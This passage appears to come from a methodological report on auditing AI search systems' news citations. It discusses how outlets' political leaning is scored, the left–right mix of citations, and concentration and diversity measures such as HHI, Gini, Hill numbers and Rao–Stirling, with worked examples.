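Reliability ratings and political leaning are also correlated. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) reports that right-leaning sites tend to have lower credibility scores in NewsGuard's database. Whether the sites or the raters are responsible for this gap, a system that prefers highly rated outlets will cite fewer right-leaning ones. An auditor can partly separate the effects of reliability and leaning by comparing how often the system cites left- and right-leaning outlets with similar reliability scores.

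### Two ways to score an outlet's leaning

One way to measure leaning is to look at who shares an outlet's articles. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and recorded the websites that each person linked to between 2011 and 2022. Let r be the share of Republicans in this panel who shared a given site, and d the share of Democrats. The site's score is

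(r − d) / (r + d)

The score is −1 if only Democrats shared the site and +1 if only Republicans did. CNN scores −0.132, which means Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

The other way is to have people judge the outlet, as Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) does. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes MBFC's scale, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The outlet's positions on economic policy and social values determine 70% of the score, and the balance of its reporting and editorials determines the rest.

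Audience scores are available for far more sites, over 129,000 in this dataset, and don't depend on a rater's politics. But they don't measure content, and Yang and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not necessarily mean neutral. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with three other audience-based or sharing-based scores, 0.77 with MBFC and 0.74 with AllSides, another rating organisation. Audience scores and raters' scores therefore put outlets in a broadly similar order, but can place the centre differently.

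NBC News, for example, counts as centre in Yang's study, which used the audience scores. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used MBFC's scores with cut-offs at ±3.5, and classed it as left-leaning because it scored −3.6.

These scales also work badly outside the United States. The audience scores place Le Monde, El País, The Hindu and Sina as left-leaning and Sohu as centre. Those labels reflect which Americans shared the sites and reveal little about French, Spanish, Indian or Chinese politics. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found no reliable measure of leaning for its European and Chinese outlets and labelled them by geography alone.

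### How often AI answers cite each side

Yang classed outlets scoring below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above 0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as centre. At a score of −0.33, Democrats are twice as likely as Republicans to share a site, so the centre includes outlets with a considerable partisan tilt.

| Share of news citations | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
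| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then neither row adds up to 100%.)

Yang describes a "pronounced liberal bias", noting that left-leaning and centre outlets together received over 98% of news citations. Grouping the centre with the right would be just as legitimate, and those outlets together received between 73.6% and 85.5%. Better evidence of bias is that left-leaning outlets received about 20 times as many of Perplexity's citations as right-leaning ones, and more than 40 times as many of OpenAI's. Whether this gap is unfair depends on the baseline it is compared with.

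Moving the cut-offs could change the headline finding, because a few outlets account for so many citations. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and AP 12.2%, and both count as centre. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a score of −0.20. A cut-off at −0.15 would then raise OpenAI's left-leaning share from 14.5% to at least 49.5%. The finding would change from "mostly centre" to "half left-leaning", even though the model had cited the same pages. Auditors should therefore publish the whole distribution of scores and show the result at several cut-offs.

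Foreign outlets also make up much of the left-leaning share. Among OpenAI's 20 most cited news sites, the left-leaning ones received 6.1% of its news citations, and El País, Le Monde and RBC account for 3.9 percentage points of that. For Google, Al Jazeera, Sina and The Hindu account for 4.6 of 5.6 points. For Perplexity, Sina and RBC account for 2.8 of 3.6. American conservatives may rarely share these sites simply because they rarely read the foreign press. This could also explain why the left-leaning share was about 10 percentage points higher for users in Russia and Mexico than for users in the United States, even for questions in English.

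A later study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), reports the same pattern in GPT models with web search, which tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings. The site they cited most, PolitiFact, scores about −0.3, which would count as centre under Yang's cut-offs. Both studies used the same audience scores, so their agreement does not show that the scores are valid.

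Aral and colleagues sent more than 11,000 queries to Google and found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than ordinary search results did. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because Yang measured the mix of citations in chatbot answers, while Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with ordinary search, which may itself lean left. The two studies also used different labels. Aral and colleagues used MBFC's ratings and counted its "Left-Center" category as left. They could match only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews to a rating, so their result doesn't cover the rest.

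*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an Icelandic audit, used a national survey to measure the politics of each outlet's audience rather than applying an American scale. Of 153 citations to outlets in the survey, 57% went to those with right-leaning audiences. But the 153 citations went to only nine outlets, and the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. With so few outlets, the absence of a large one can determine which way the citations lean overall.

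There is good evidence that OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's models rarely cited right-leaning American outlets in early 2025. The evidence for the same leaning across products and countries is much weaker.

### From the outlet to the article

Auditors often treat an outlet's leaning as the position of the cited article. Suppose that 70% of articles on rent control in left-leaning outlets support it and 30% oppose it, while right-leaning outlets have the opposite mix. An answer cites eight articles from left-leaning outlets and two from right-leaning ones. If these articles are typical of their outlets, about 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.2 of the ten support rent control. Labelling them by outlet would give a split of 80 to 20 instead of about 62 to 38. The articles may also be atypical, since a system could pick only the opposing articles from left-leaning outlets and the outlet labels would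 be the same.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) shows how article and outlet labels can disagree. Its main score counts articles containing misinformation or conspiracy theories as neither left nor right, whatever their publisher's rating. When the study used the publishers' ratings instead, four of the five such articles were classed as right-leaning, and the fifth had no rating. Outlet labels are adequate for describing which outlets a system favours, but a claim about which arguments readers encounter requires labelling the articles themselves.

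## Measuring how concentrated the citations are

After crediting every link to a source, the auditor has a list of sources with a citation count for each. Economists work with similar lists when they study firms' sales, ecologists when they count animals of different species, and statisticians when they compare incomes. Auditors have borrowed formulas from all three fields, and which of two systems is rated more concentrated can depend on the formula. The example below shows this with two invented systems that have each produced 100 citations.

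- System A cites 10 domains, 10 times each.
- System B cites 50 domains. Ten of them receive 6 citations each, and the other 40 receive one each.

B is the more concentrated of the two by one popular measure, even though most people would say it draws on a wider range of sources.

### The formulas

Let N be the number of domains with at least one citation, and let pᵢ be domain i's share of all the citations.

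The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Economists call it a concentration ratio and often calculate it for the four largest firms in an industry. The top ten domains receive all of A's citations and 60% of B's.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index adds up the squares of all the shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ pᵢ²

Albert Hirschman used the square root of this sum in 1945 to study countries' foreign trade, and Orris Herfindahl used the sum itself in 1950 to study the American steel industry. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A domain with 30% of the citations adds 900 points, while ten domains with 3% each add only 90 in total. Before it is multiplied by 10,000, the index is the probability that two citations drawn at random, with replacement, go to the same domain. This probability is 10% for A and 4% for B, so their HHIs are 1,000 and 400.

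The Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912 and economists mostly use for incomes, compares every domain with every other. If xᵢ is the number of citations that domain i received and x̄ is the average number per domain, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N²x̄)

All of A's domains have the same count, so every difference is zero and the Gini is zero. In B, each of the 10 popular domains differs by 5 from each of the 40 others. The formula counts every pair in both directions, so the differences add up to 2 × 10 × 40 × 5 = 4,000. The denominator is 2 × 50² × 2 = 10,000, which gives a Gini of 0.40.

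Shannon entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is higher when the next citation's domain is harder to guess. A's entropy is 2.30 and B's is 3.53.

In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill showed that several of these measures belong to one family, now called Hill numbers or effective numbers:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The auditor chooses the order, q, which sets how much rarely cited domains count. At order 0, every cited domain counts equally, so D equals N. At order 2, D is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, or 10,000/HHI, and domains with one or two citations hardly matter. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1, D approaches e^H, the exponential of the entropy. In each case, D is the number of equally cited domains that would be as diverse as the real list.

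| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 share | 100% | 60% |
| HHI | 1,000 | 400 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.40 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.30 | 3.53 |
| Effective number, order 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 10 | 34.1 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 10 | 25 |

### Why effective numbers can be compared as ratios

The ratio of two systems' entropies doesn't show how many times more diverse one is than the other, so B is not necessarily 1.5 times as diverse as A even though its entropy is 1.5 times as high. If a system goes from citing ten domains equally to citing twenty equally, its range has doubled in the ordinary sense, but its entropy rises by only 30%, from 2.30 to 3.00. If a system goes from 100 equally cited domains to 200, its range has also doubled, but its entropy rises by only 15%, from 4.61 to 5.30, because it started with more domains.

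Effective numbers double in both cases, and they do so for uneven lists too. If an auditor merges two lists of the same size and the same pattern of shares, with no domain in common, the merged list has twice the effective number of either one, at every order. So B is 3.4 times as diverse as A at order 1, and 2.5 times at order 2. Entropy also changes with the base of the logarithm (A's is 3.32 in base 2, which computer scientists use), whereas A's effective number is 10 in any base.

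Ratios of HHI values are also meaningful, because HHI is 10,000 divided by the effective number of order 2. Differences in HHI are misleading. A fall from 1,000 to 500 adds the equivalent of ten equally cited domains, and a fall from 100 to 91 adds about as many.

It helps to report several orders because they can rank two systems differently. Suppose one system gives 30 of its 100 citations to Wikipedia and one each to 70 other sites, while another cites 20 sites five times each. The Wikipedia-heavy system has effective numbers of 71, 36.0 and 10.3 at orders 0, 1 and 2, while the other has 20 at every order. The Wikipedia-heavy system is more diverse if rarely cited sites count fully, but less diverse if the auditor mainly cares about dominance, so the auditor has to state the concern before ranking them. The top-k share has the same problem, though it is harder to see. The Wikipedia-heavy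 system has the higher top-1 share (30% against 5%) but the lower top-20 share (49% against 100%), so an auditor who picks k after looking at the data can choose which system looks more diverse.

### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

The Gini coefficient measures only how unequally citations are distributed among the domains on the list. A list of two, ten or a thousand equally cited domains scores 0. When a system adds sites that it cites only once, its sources become more diverse in the everyday sense, but the Gini rises because those sites have far fewer citations than the popular ones. This is why B has a higher Gini than A, even though it cites five times as many domains.

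The result also depends on whether the list includes domains with no citations. Suppose A's ten domains are all among B's 50, and the auditor calculates both Ginis over those 50. B's Gini stays at 0.40, but A now has 40 domains with zero citations, so its Gini rises from 0 to 0.80. The ranking has reversed even though neither system has changed its behaviour. The Gini suits incomes because a country has a definite population, which includes people with no income. Citation audits usually leave out every site the system never cited, since nobody could list them all.

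This explains why, in the news citations that Yang extracted from Search Arena, Perplexity's models had a higher Gini than Google's but gave a smaller share of their citations to their 20 most-cited outlets. Yang attributes this largely to Perplexity's long tail of outlets with one or two citations. The HHI can also be roughly calculated from the published shares of the top 20 outlets. For OpenAI, the squares of these shares add up to about 800. No other outlet had more than 0.4% of the citations, so the rest together can add at most 13 points. The HHI is less certain for Google and Perplexity because most of their citations went to outlets outside the top 20.

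| News citations | Outlets cited | Top-20 share | Gini | HHI, calculated from the shares | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 | about 800 | about 12 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 | about 70–125 | about 80–145 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 | about 50–105 | about 95–190 |

Judging by the Gini coefficients, Perplexity looks closer to OpenAI than to Google, but its effective number of outlets was more than seven times OpenAI's. OpenAI's models cited 707 news outlets, but so unevenly that the list was only as diverse as 12 equally cited outlets. The ranges for Perplexity and Google overlap at order 2, so it is unclear which was less concentrated by that measure.

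In *Synthetic Sources?*, too, a high Gini is no reason to think that the systems drew on few sites. Of the four systems that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested, ChatGPT had the highest Gini, at 0.65, followed by Gemini at 0.60, Perplexity at 0.56 and Copilot at 0.49. But ChatGPT also cited the most domains, 3,964, more than twice Perplexity's 1,750. The pooled Gini was higher still, at 0.68, even though the pool includes every domain that any of the systems cited. In that pool, 59% of the domains were cited once and another 17% twice, so the systems rarely used most of the sites they cited.

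### Two studies that seem to contradict each other

Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search systems with Google's and Bing's ordinary results on the same 55,936 queries, and every AI system had a lower Gini coefficient across domains.

| System | Gini | Citations collected |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 0.89 | |
| Google | 0.87 | |
| Copilot | 0.86 | 1,029,015 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.85 | 414,524 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 206,590 |
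| Perplexity | 0.83 | 280,699 |
| Gemini | 0.77 | 182,541 |
| Grok | 0.76 | 62,420 |

They conclude that AI systems cite a greater diversity of domains than ordinary search does. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* (May 2026), the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, at least for news. He calculated HHIs for four AI tools and found them far higher than those for news reached through search, social media or aggregators, and higher even than those for direct visits to news sites.

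Nielsen's figures for the AI tools come from IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026), a report by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Powell and Jung had Claude generate 100 news queries, ran them through the four tools in October and November 2025, and analysed more than 2,500 links. They counted only links within the text of the answers, and counted each link once however often it appeared. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the queries. IPPR's press release, *Revealed* (2026), also reports how often the outlet each tool cited most appeared in an answer at all.

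| Tool | Most cited outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 27% | 58% |

Only shares of links can be used to calculate an HHI, because they add up to 100% across outlets. Shares of answers can add up to more, since one answer can cite several outlets. For ChatGPT, squaring the Guardian's 58% share of answers would add 3,364 points to the index, while squaring its 27% share of links adds the correct 729.

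Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. One system can have both a lower Gini and a higher HHI than another, as System A does compared with B, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. Zhang and colleagues' Ginis are also weaker evidence of diversity than they appear. Only Gemini and Grok, the two systems that cited least, differed significantly from both Google and Bing, while ChatGPT differed only from Google. Among the six AI systems, the Gini rises almost in step with the number of citations collected. This would be expected even if all six chose sources in the same way, because as an audit grows, popular domains accumulate hundreds of citations while new domains keep entering with one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts may explain part of the gap. Differences in sample size also make it unwise to compare Ginis between studies. ChatGPT scored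 0.85 in Zhang and colleagues' study and 0.65 in *Synthetic Sources?*, which used far fewer queries.

The kind of query probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues counted citations to every type of website, on queries drawn mostly from trending subjects. Powell and Jung asked about British news and looked only at links to journalism, about 40% of the total. Yang's data also cover only news outlets, so comparing the HHI in these two studies shows how large the effect of the query could be. In the British study, one brand received 31% of Perplexity's links, which contributes 961 points, so Perplexity's HHI must be at least 961, compared with at most about 105 in Yang's data. Gemini's must be at least 1,369, compared with about 125 for Google's models in Yang's data. For both companies, the difference is at least ninefold. OpenAI is the exception, with at least 729 in the British study and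 about 800 in Yang's. The queries aren't the only thing that changed, since Yang's data are from months earlier and come from the models rather than the consumer products. But Search Arena contains questions in some 70 languages from 136 countries, which spreads the news citations over Indian, Chinese, Russian and Spanish outlets as well as American and British ones. Far fewer outlets are candidates for citation when the queries are 100 English questions about one country's news.

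Nielsen's restriction to each tool's top ten news brands matters less, unless the shares were rescaled. The omitted brands have small shares, so their squares add little to the HHI. If the tenth brand has 2% of the links and brands outside the top ten have 20%, the omitted brands could add at most 40 points. But rescaling the ten shares to total 100% would increase each share by a quarter in this example and raise the HHI by more than half, for instance from 1,500 to about 2,340. Nielsen describes the calculation as based on the share of references going to each of the top ten brands, which is compatible with either method. Rescaling would raise the figures for the less concentrated routes even more, because their top ten brands hold a smaller part of the total, so it can't explain why the AI tools score higher. It could, however, push a tool above 2,000, which Nielsen mentions as the threshold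 for a highly concentrated market. That threshold comes from competition policy, where officials want to know whether a merger would let firms raise prices, and there is no particular reason to think it also marks a danger for readers.

The comparison data is also not like for like, as Nielsen warns. The figures for other routes to news describe British users in 2017. They probably come from the tracking described in the Reuters Institute's *Mapping Online News Discovery for Computer Users in the UK*, which followed what more than 3,400 people read on desktop and laptop computers for about a month that spring. Those figures cover pages that people opened on subjects they cared about, while Powell and Jung's cover links that a tool offered in reply to questions not asked out of curiosity. The news business also changed in the eight years between the two datasets.

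The gap between AI tools and search is easier to believe than the gap between AI tools and direct visits. Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), in *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals*, found that direct traffic to British news sites was highly concentrated, and traffic from search, social media and aggregators much less so. If one brand received half of all direct visits, which is plausible in Britain because of the BBC, the HHI for direct visits would be at least 2,500. ChatGPT's HHI across all its news links can't be much higher, because no outlet had more than 27% of them. The most concentrated list possible under that limit has three outlets at 27% and one at 19%, for an HHI of about 2,550, and the real list was surely less concentrated.

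*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) avoids the difference in years by comparing search and AI systems in 2025, using a marketing company's estimates of visits to 8,082 news and media sites. The HHI was 57 for visits from ordinary search. For visits from AI systems, it ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, roughly three to eight times as high. The effective number of equally visited sites was 175 for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity. This is the best evidence that AI systems are more concentrated than search, because the comparison uses the same sites, year and measure for both.

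This evidence is about clicks, though, so a few popular citations can dominate the traffic even if the system cites widely. Perplexity users may also ask about different things than Google users. The list of sites extends well beyond news, too. Academic journals received 10–16% of the visits from AI systems and 1.7% of those from search, so some of the concentration could come from a few large scientific sites.

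Zhou and colleagues tested one possible explanation for the rise, that AI systems have fewer publishers to choose from because many large ones block them. They recalculated the HHI over the sites that had not blocked Perplexity, weighting each by its 2022 search traffic. This figure rose only modestly, while the HHI of Perplexity's actual referrals climbed from about 260 in December 2022, when the data begin, to about 590 at the end of 2025. The shrinking pool of publishers therefore can't account for most of the rise by itself. Blocking may still contribute indirectly, since traffic that a blocking publisher lost tended to go to other publishers of similar size, and the publishers that block are mostly not small.

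The two findings are compatible. Over a broad mix of subjects, AI systems' citations are slightly less unequal across domains than search results are, though sample size may account for some of that. On British news, each of the four tools cited a single brand heavily. Nobody yet knows how much more concentrated those citations are than a page of Google results for the same questions. Running Powell and Jung's 100 queries through ordinary search and calculating the HHI in the same way would answer this and take little work.

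### Concentration within one answer and across many

All the figures so far pool citations from many answers, which no single reader sees. Suppose one system gives 100 answers that all cite the same ten domains, and another gives 100 answers that each cite two domains, with no domain cited twice. The pooled effective number is 10 for the first system and 200 for the second, but someone reading a single answer gets ten domains from the first and only two from the second.

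The repetitive system is better for someone worried about what an individual learns, while the other is better for someone worried that a few publishers will shape what a whole country reads or collect all the income from links.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer, against 7.3 on a page of ordinary search results, even though the AI systems had lower pooled Ginis. A lower pooled Gini therefore doesn't mean that each reader sees more sources.

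At order 1 the two levels fit together exactly, provided every answer has equal weight and at least one citation. Take the average of the answers' entropies and raise e to that power to get the effective number within answers. Then

pooled effective number = effective number within answers × effective number of distinct answers

For the repetitive system this is 10 × 1, because all its answers cite the same sources, and for the other it is 2 × 100. Ecologists use the same formula to separate the variety of species within each site from the variation between sites. In an audit, it shows whether a high pooled figure comes from the variety of sources within each answer or only from differences between answers.

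Giving each answer equal weight is a choice, and adding up all the citations instead gives answers with longer source lists more influence. If one answer cites 18 different sites, none of them Wikipedia, and another cites only two Wikipedia pages, Wikipedia has 10% of the total citations but a 50% share when each answer counts equally. In *Synthetic Sources?*, ChatGPT cited about 20 sources per answer on the environment and 10 on politics, so adding up the citations would count each environment question about twice as much as each politics question.

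In Powell and Jung's data, ChatGPT's rank among the four tools also reverses depending on the measure. Its most-cited outlet, the Guardian, received 27% of its links, the lowest share for any tool's top outlet, but appeared in 58% of its answers, the highest share. This can happen when a tool cites many outlets in each answer, because one outlet can then appear in most answers and still receive a modest fraction of the links. ChatGPT therefore looks the least concentrated by share of links, yet its users are the most likely to see their tool's top outlet.

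Pooling across systems can also change how concentrated the citations appear. One of the key findings listed for IPPR's report is that the single most cited news source accounted for 34% of all journalistic sources in AI answers. But 34% is the average of the four tools' top shares, which belong to two different brands, the BBC and the Guardian. The BBC was missing entirely from ChatGPT and Gemini, so its average share across the four tools is (41 + 31 + 0 + 0)/4, or 18%. The Guardian could average 34% only if it tied with the BBC on the two tools where the BBC came first. One brand dominated each tool, but the tools as a group were less concentrated, and a policy on AI and the news could reasonably start from either fact.

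### Which measure for which claim

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| A handful of outlets dominate | Top-k share, with the outlets' names and a k chosen before collecting the data |
| One system draws on a wider range than another | Effective numbers of order 0, 1 and 2 |
| AI answers are more concentrated than another route to news | HHI for both, over the same outlets, period and kind of count |
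| The system neglects most of a country's newspapers | Gini over a complete list of those newspapers, including the ones it never cited |
| Readers get few sources | Median effective number per answer, and the share of answers with one source or none |
| Many users will meet a particular outlet | Share of answers that cite it |

If a report has room for only one pooled number, the effective number of order 2 is the safest. Readers can understand "as diverse as 12 equally cited outlets" without training, and the number barely changes when a larger sample adds more obscure sites. Order 0 is the most sensitive to sample size because it grows with almost every additional answer, so it needs a correction before it is used to compare systems that cite different amounts.

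Publishing the counts for every source is even better. Yang's list of 20 shares was enough to calculate OpenAI's HHI to within about 2% months after the study, although the list wasn't published for that purpose. Readers can't calculate the HHI, the top-20 share or the number of outlets from a Gini coefficient alone.

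## Allowing for how alike the sources are

An auditor who reports that a system's news citations are as diverse as 12 equally cited outlets is assuming that the outlets have nothing in common. The number would still be 12 if they had all printed the same wire report. Ecologists have the same problem. Leinster and Cobbold (2012) point out in *Measuring diversity* that the usual indices give six species of barnacle the same diversity score as six dramatically different species.

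### Variety, evenness and disparity

Much of the work on this problem comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations. It builds on Stirling (2007), who argued in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* that researchers in fields from ecology to energy policy all mean some combination of the same three properties by "diversity":

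- variety, the number of kinds of thing;
- evenness, how equal their shares are (Stirling's word was "balance", which in an audit means the match with a baseline);
- disparity, how different the kinds are from one another.

None of the three is enough to measure diversity alone. Variety can mislead because twenty varieties of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity can also mislead, since an electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones.

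Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, applied the idea to articles about biomolecular motors. They assigned each article's references to scientific fields and calculated the distance between every two fields from their citation patterns. Using these distances makes the result less sensitive to arbitrary categories. "Nanoscience & Nanotechnology" was only 0.035 from general materials science, which was 0.19 from applied physics. Adding nanoscience to the list of fields therefore raises variety by one but barely changes a score that allows for distance. Zhang, Rousseau and Glänzel (2016), in *Diversity of references as an indicator of the interdisciplinarity of journals*, used the same approach for whole journals.

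Websites are harder to classify by subject because the web has no agreed equivalent of the fixed list of fields that bibliometricians can take from a database. Sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube also cover nearly every subject, so for them it makes more sense to compare the cited pages than the sites.

A large distance between sources also means something different in a model answer than in a paper. A paper that cites distant fields is probably combining different kinds of knowledge, but a citation to a car repair page in an answer about rent control is probably a mistake. Both would raise a diversity score based on subject matter, so an auditor should remove irrelevant pages before scoring or measure a difference other than subject.

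### The Rao–Stirling score

The statistician C. R. Rao proposed the standard formula in 1982, and Stirling recommended it for general use. Let pᵢ be source i's share of the citations and dᵢⱼ the distance between sources i and j, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Then

Δ = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

This is the average difference between two citations drawn at random, with replacement. Suppose a system cites four sources equally, and each pair of sources differs by 0.1. Counting both directions, there are 12 pairs of different sources, and each contributes 1/4 × 1/4 × 0.1, so the score is 0.075. If each pair differs by 0.8 instead, the score is 0.6.

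Ratios of these scores are misleading, as ratios of entropies are, so it is better to convert them to effective numbers. The average similarity between two citations is 1 − Δ, and the effective number is its reciprocal:

effective number = 1/(1 − Δ)

The four similar sources are as diverse as 1.08 completely different ones, and the four dissimilar sources are as diverse as 2.5. If every distance between sources were 1, the result would be 4, the ordinary Hill number of order 2.

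Adding more sources of the same kind barely raises the score. A system that cited a thousand sources equally, with every pair 0.1 apart, would still score only 1.11.

Stirling counted each pair once instead of twice, which halves the scores to 0.0375 and 0.3. The conversion doesn't work with halved scores, so an auditor who takes a score from another study should check whether that study counted each pair once or twice.

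### The general family

Leinster and Cobbold extended Hill numbers to allow for similarity at any order q. Let zᵢⱼ = 1 − dᵢⱼ be the similarity between two sources, and let

aᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

be the average similarity between source i and a citation drawn at random, which they call the source's "ordinariness". Then

D = (Σ pᵢ aᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

At order 2 this equals 1/(1 − Δ), and if no two sources have anything in common, it gives the ordinary Hill numbers.

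Suppose an answer cites ten sites once each, but seven of them carry the same AP report and the other three have nothing in common with it or with each other. The ordinary effective number is 10 at every order. The similarity-adjusted number is 4 at order 0, because there are four distinct reports. It falls to 2.6 at order 1 and 1.9 at order 2, because most of the citations lead to the same text. The auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to merge the seven copies, since merging identical sources doesn't change the adjusted number.

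Some distances have no upper limit. Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting such a distance to a similarity with the formula z = e^(−ud), but the auditor then has to choose the constant u. For four equally cited sources that are all a distance of 1 apart, the order-2 result is 1.9 if u is 1 and 2.8 if u is 2.

None of the findings about AI search discussed so far uses Rao–Stirling or Leinster–Cobbold measures, so those studies offer no typical values for comparison. Researchers have brought the Leinster–Cobbold formula to another kind of AI output, the places that appear in generated images, in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026). (That paper states that the Hill number is always smaller than the Leinster–Cobbold number. In fact it is never smaller, because allowing for similarity can only reduce the effective number of sources.)

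### Where the distances come from

Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) write in *Diversity of What?* that studies of recommender systems, which choose articles or programmes for users, often measure diversity as the distance between items in topic, category or tone. They interviewed 12 people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and found ideas of diversity so varied that they doubt a standard definition will emerge. An auditor of AI search can choose from at least five kinds of distance.

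| Distance | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | A model turns each page into a list of numbers, and the auditor compares the lists | Pages on opposite sides of a dispute can be close because they discuss the same subject |
| Shared links | Compare which other sites link to each source | New and obscure sites have few links |
| Audience overlap | Compare who reads or shares each source | Two sites can have the same readers but different content |
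| Ownership | 0 for the same owner, 1 for different owners | Papers with different owners may carry the same wire report |
| Stance | Compare the positions that the pages take | Someone has to label every page, separately for each dispute |

The choice can reverse a ranking. Take again the city that is considering a charge on drivers. Answer A cites four pages, from a ministry, a hospital, a bank and a cycling club, all in favour. Answer B cites editorials from four local papers with one owner, two on each side. Suppose that the text distance is 0.6 between any two of A's pages and 0.2 between any two of B's, and that the stance distance is 1 between opposite sides and 0 otherwise. The effective numbers of order 2 are then:

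| Distance | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Text | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Stance | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A is more diverse by ownership and text, but B is more diverse by stance. Averaging the distances still requires the auditor to choose how much weight each one gets. If the auditor combines only ownership and stance, A is more diverse when stance has less than 60% of the weight, and B is when it has more. For a claim about whether readers meet opposing arguments, only the stance distance is relevant.

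### The dispute over a combined score

Bibliometricians disagree about whether a single number should combine variety, evenness and disparity. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, calculated Rao–Stirling scores for 11,487 scientific journals and found that 89% were above 0.5. Converting the scores to effective numbers largely solves this bunching. The 25 journals with the most diverse references had nearly the same scores, between 0.909 and 0.942, but their effective numbers range from 11 to 17. Conversion won't help an auditor whose text distances are all small, because the effective numbers will bunch just above 1.

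Conversion also leaves the ranking unchanged, which Leydesdorff and colleagues found implausible. In an earlier study of the patents of 20 cities, Rotterdam and Jerusalem had scored above Shanghai and Paris. Among journals, the highest scorers were mainly national journals from less-developed countries. This is weak evidence against the formula because, as Leydesdorff and colleagues concede, these journals may really cite very different fields, and there is no ground truth for interdisciplinarity. A journal can have diverse references without doing the interdisciplinary work that science policy values.

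They have a better case against the formula's structure. It combines distances with products of shares, and *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) argues that two factors cannot cover three concepts. An auditor who sees the score rise can't tell from the score alone whether variety, evenness or disparity increased. Leydesdorff and colleagues therefore propose to measure each part separately and then multiply:

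DIV = (n/N) × (1 − Gini) × average distance

Here n is the number of sources cited and N the number available. If a system cites 4 of 20 available sources equally, and they are 0.8 apart, DIV is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16.

DIV would be a poor choice for an auditor who mainly wants to allow for how alike the sources are. Across the journals' reference lists, its rank correlation was 0.92 with variety but only 0.02 with disparity, so ranking these journals by DIV was almost the same as ranking them by how many other journals they cited. For Rao–Stirling, the correlations were −0.03 with variety and 0.69 with disparity.

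The bibliometrician Ronald Rousseau recounts his further objections in *Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinarity, and diversity* (Rousseau, 2023). One is that N is often unknown, as it is for the web. Another is that DIV uses only the total of the distances, regardless of which sources are cited most. Suppose a system cites three sites, two of which carry the same report while the third is completely different. If the two copies receive 45% of the citations each and the third site 10%, the effective number from Rao–Stirling is 1.2. If the third site swaps shares with one of the copies, the number rises to 2.0, as it should, but DIV stays the same.

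Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann accepted in their reply, *Diversity Measurement*, that DIV loses this information. They also adopted Rousseau's suggestion of multiplying DIV by N, which removes the need to know N. The result is meant to be an effective number, but it fails when sources are similar. Four equally cited sources that are 0.1 apart would score 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than one source.

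Nor does the Gini coefficient separate evenness from variety completely. With two sources, 1 − Gini can't fall below 0.5, while with 100 it can fall to 0.01. Rousseau now prefers an evenness measure whose range doesn't depend on the number of sources, such as

(D − 1)/(n − 1)

where D is the ordinary effective number of order 2. The invented System B, which cited 50 domains and had an effective number of 25, scores 24/49, or 0.49.

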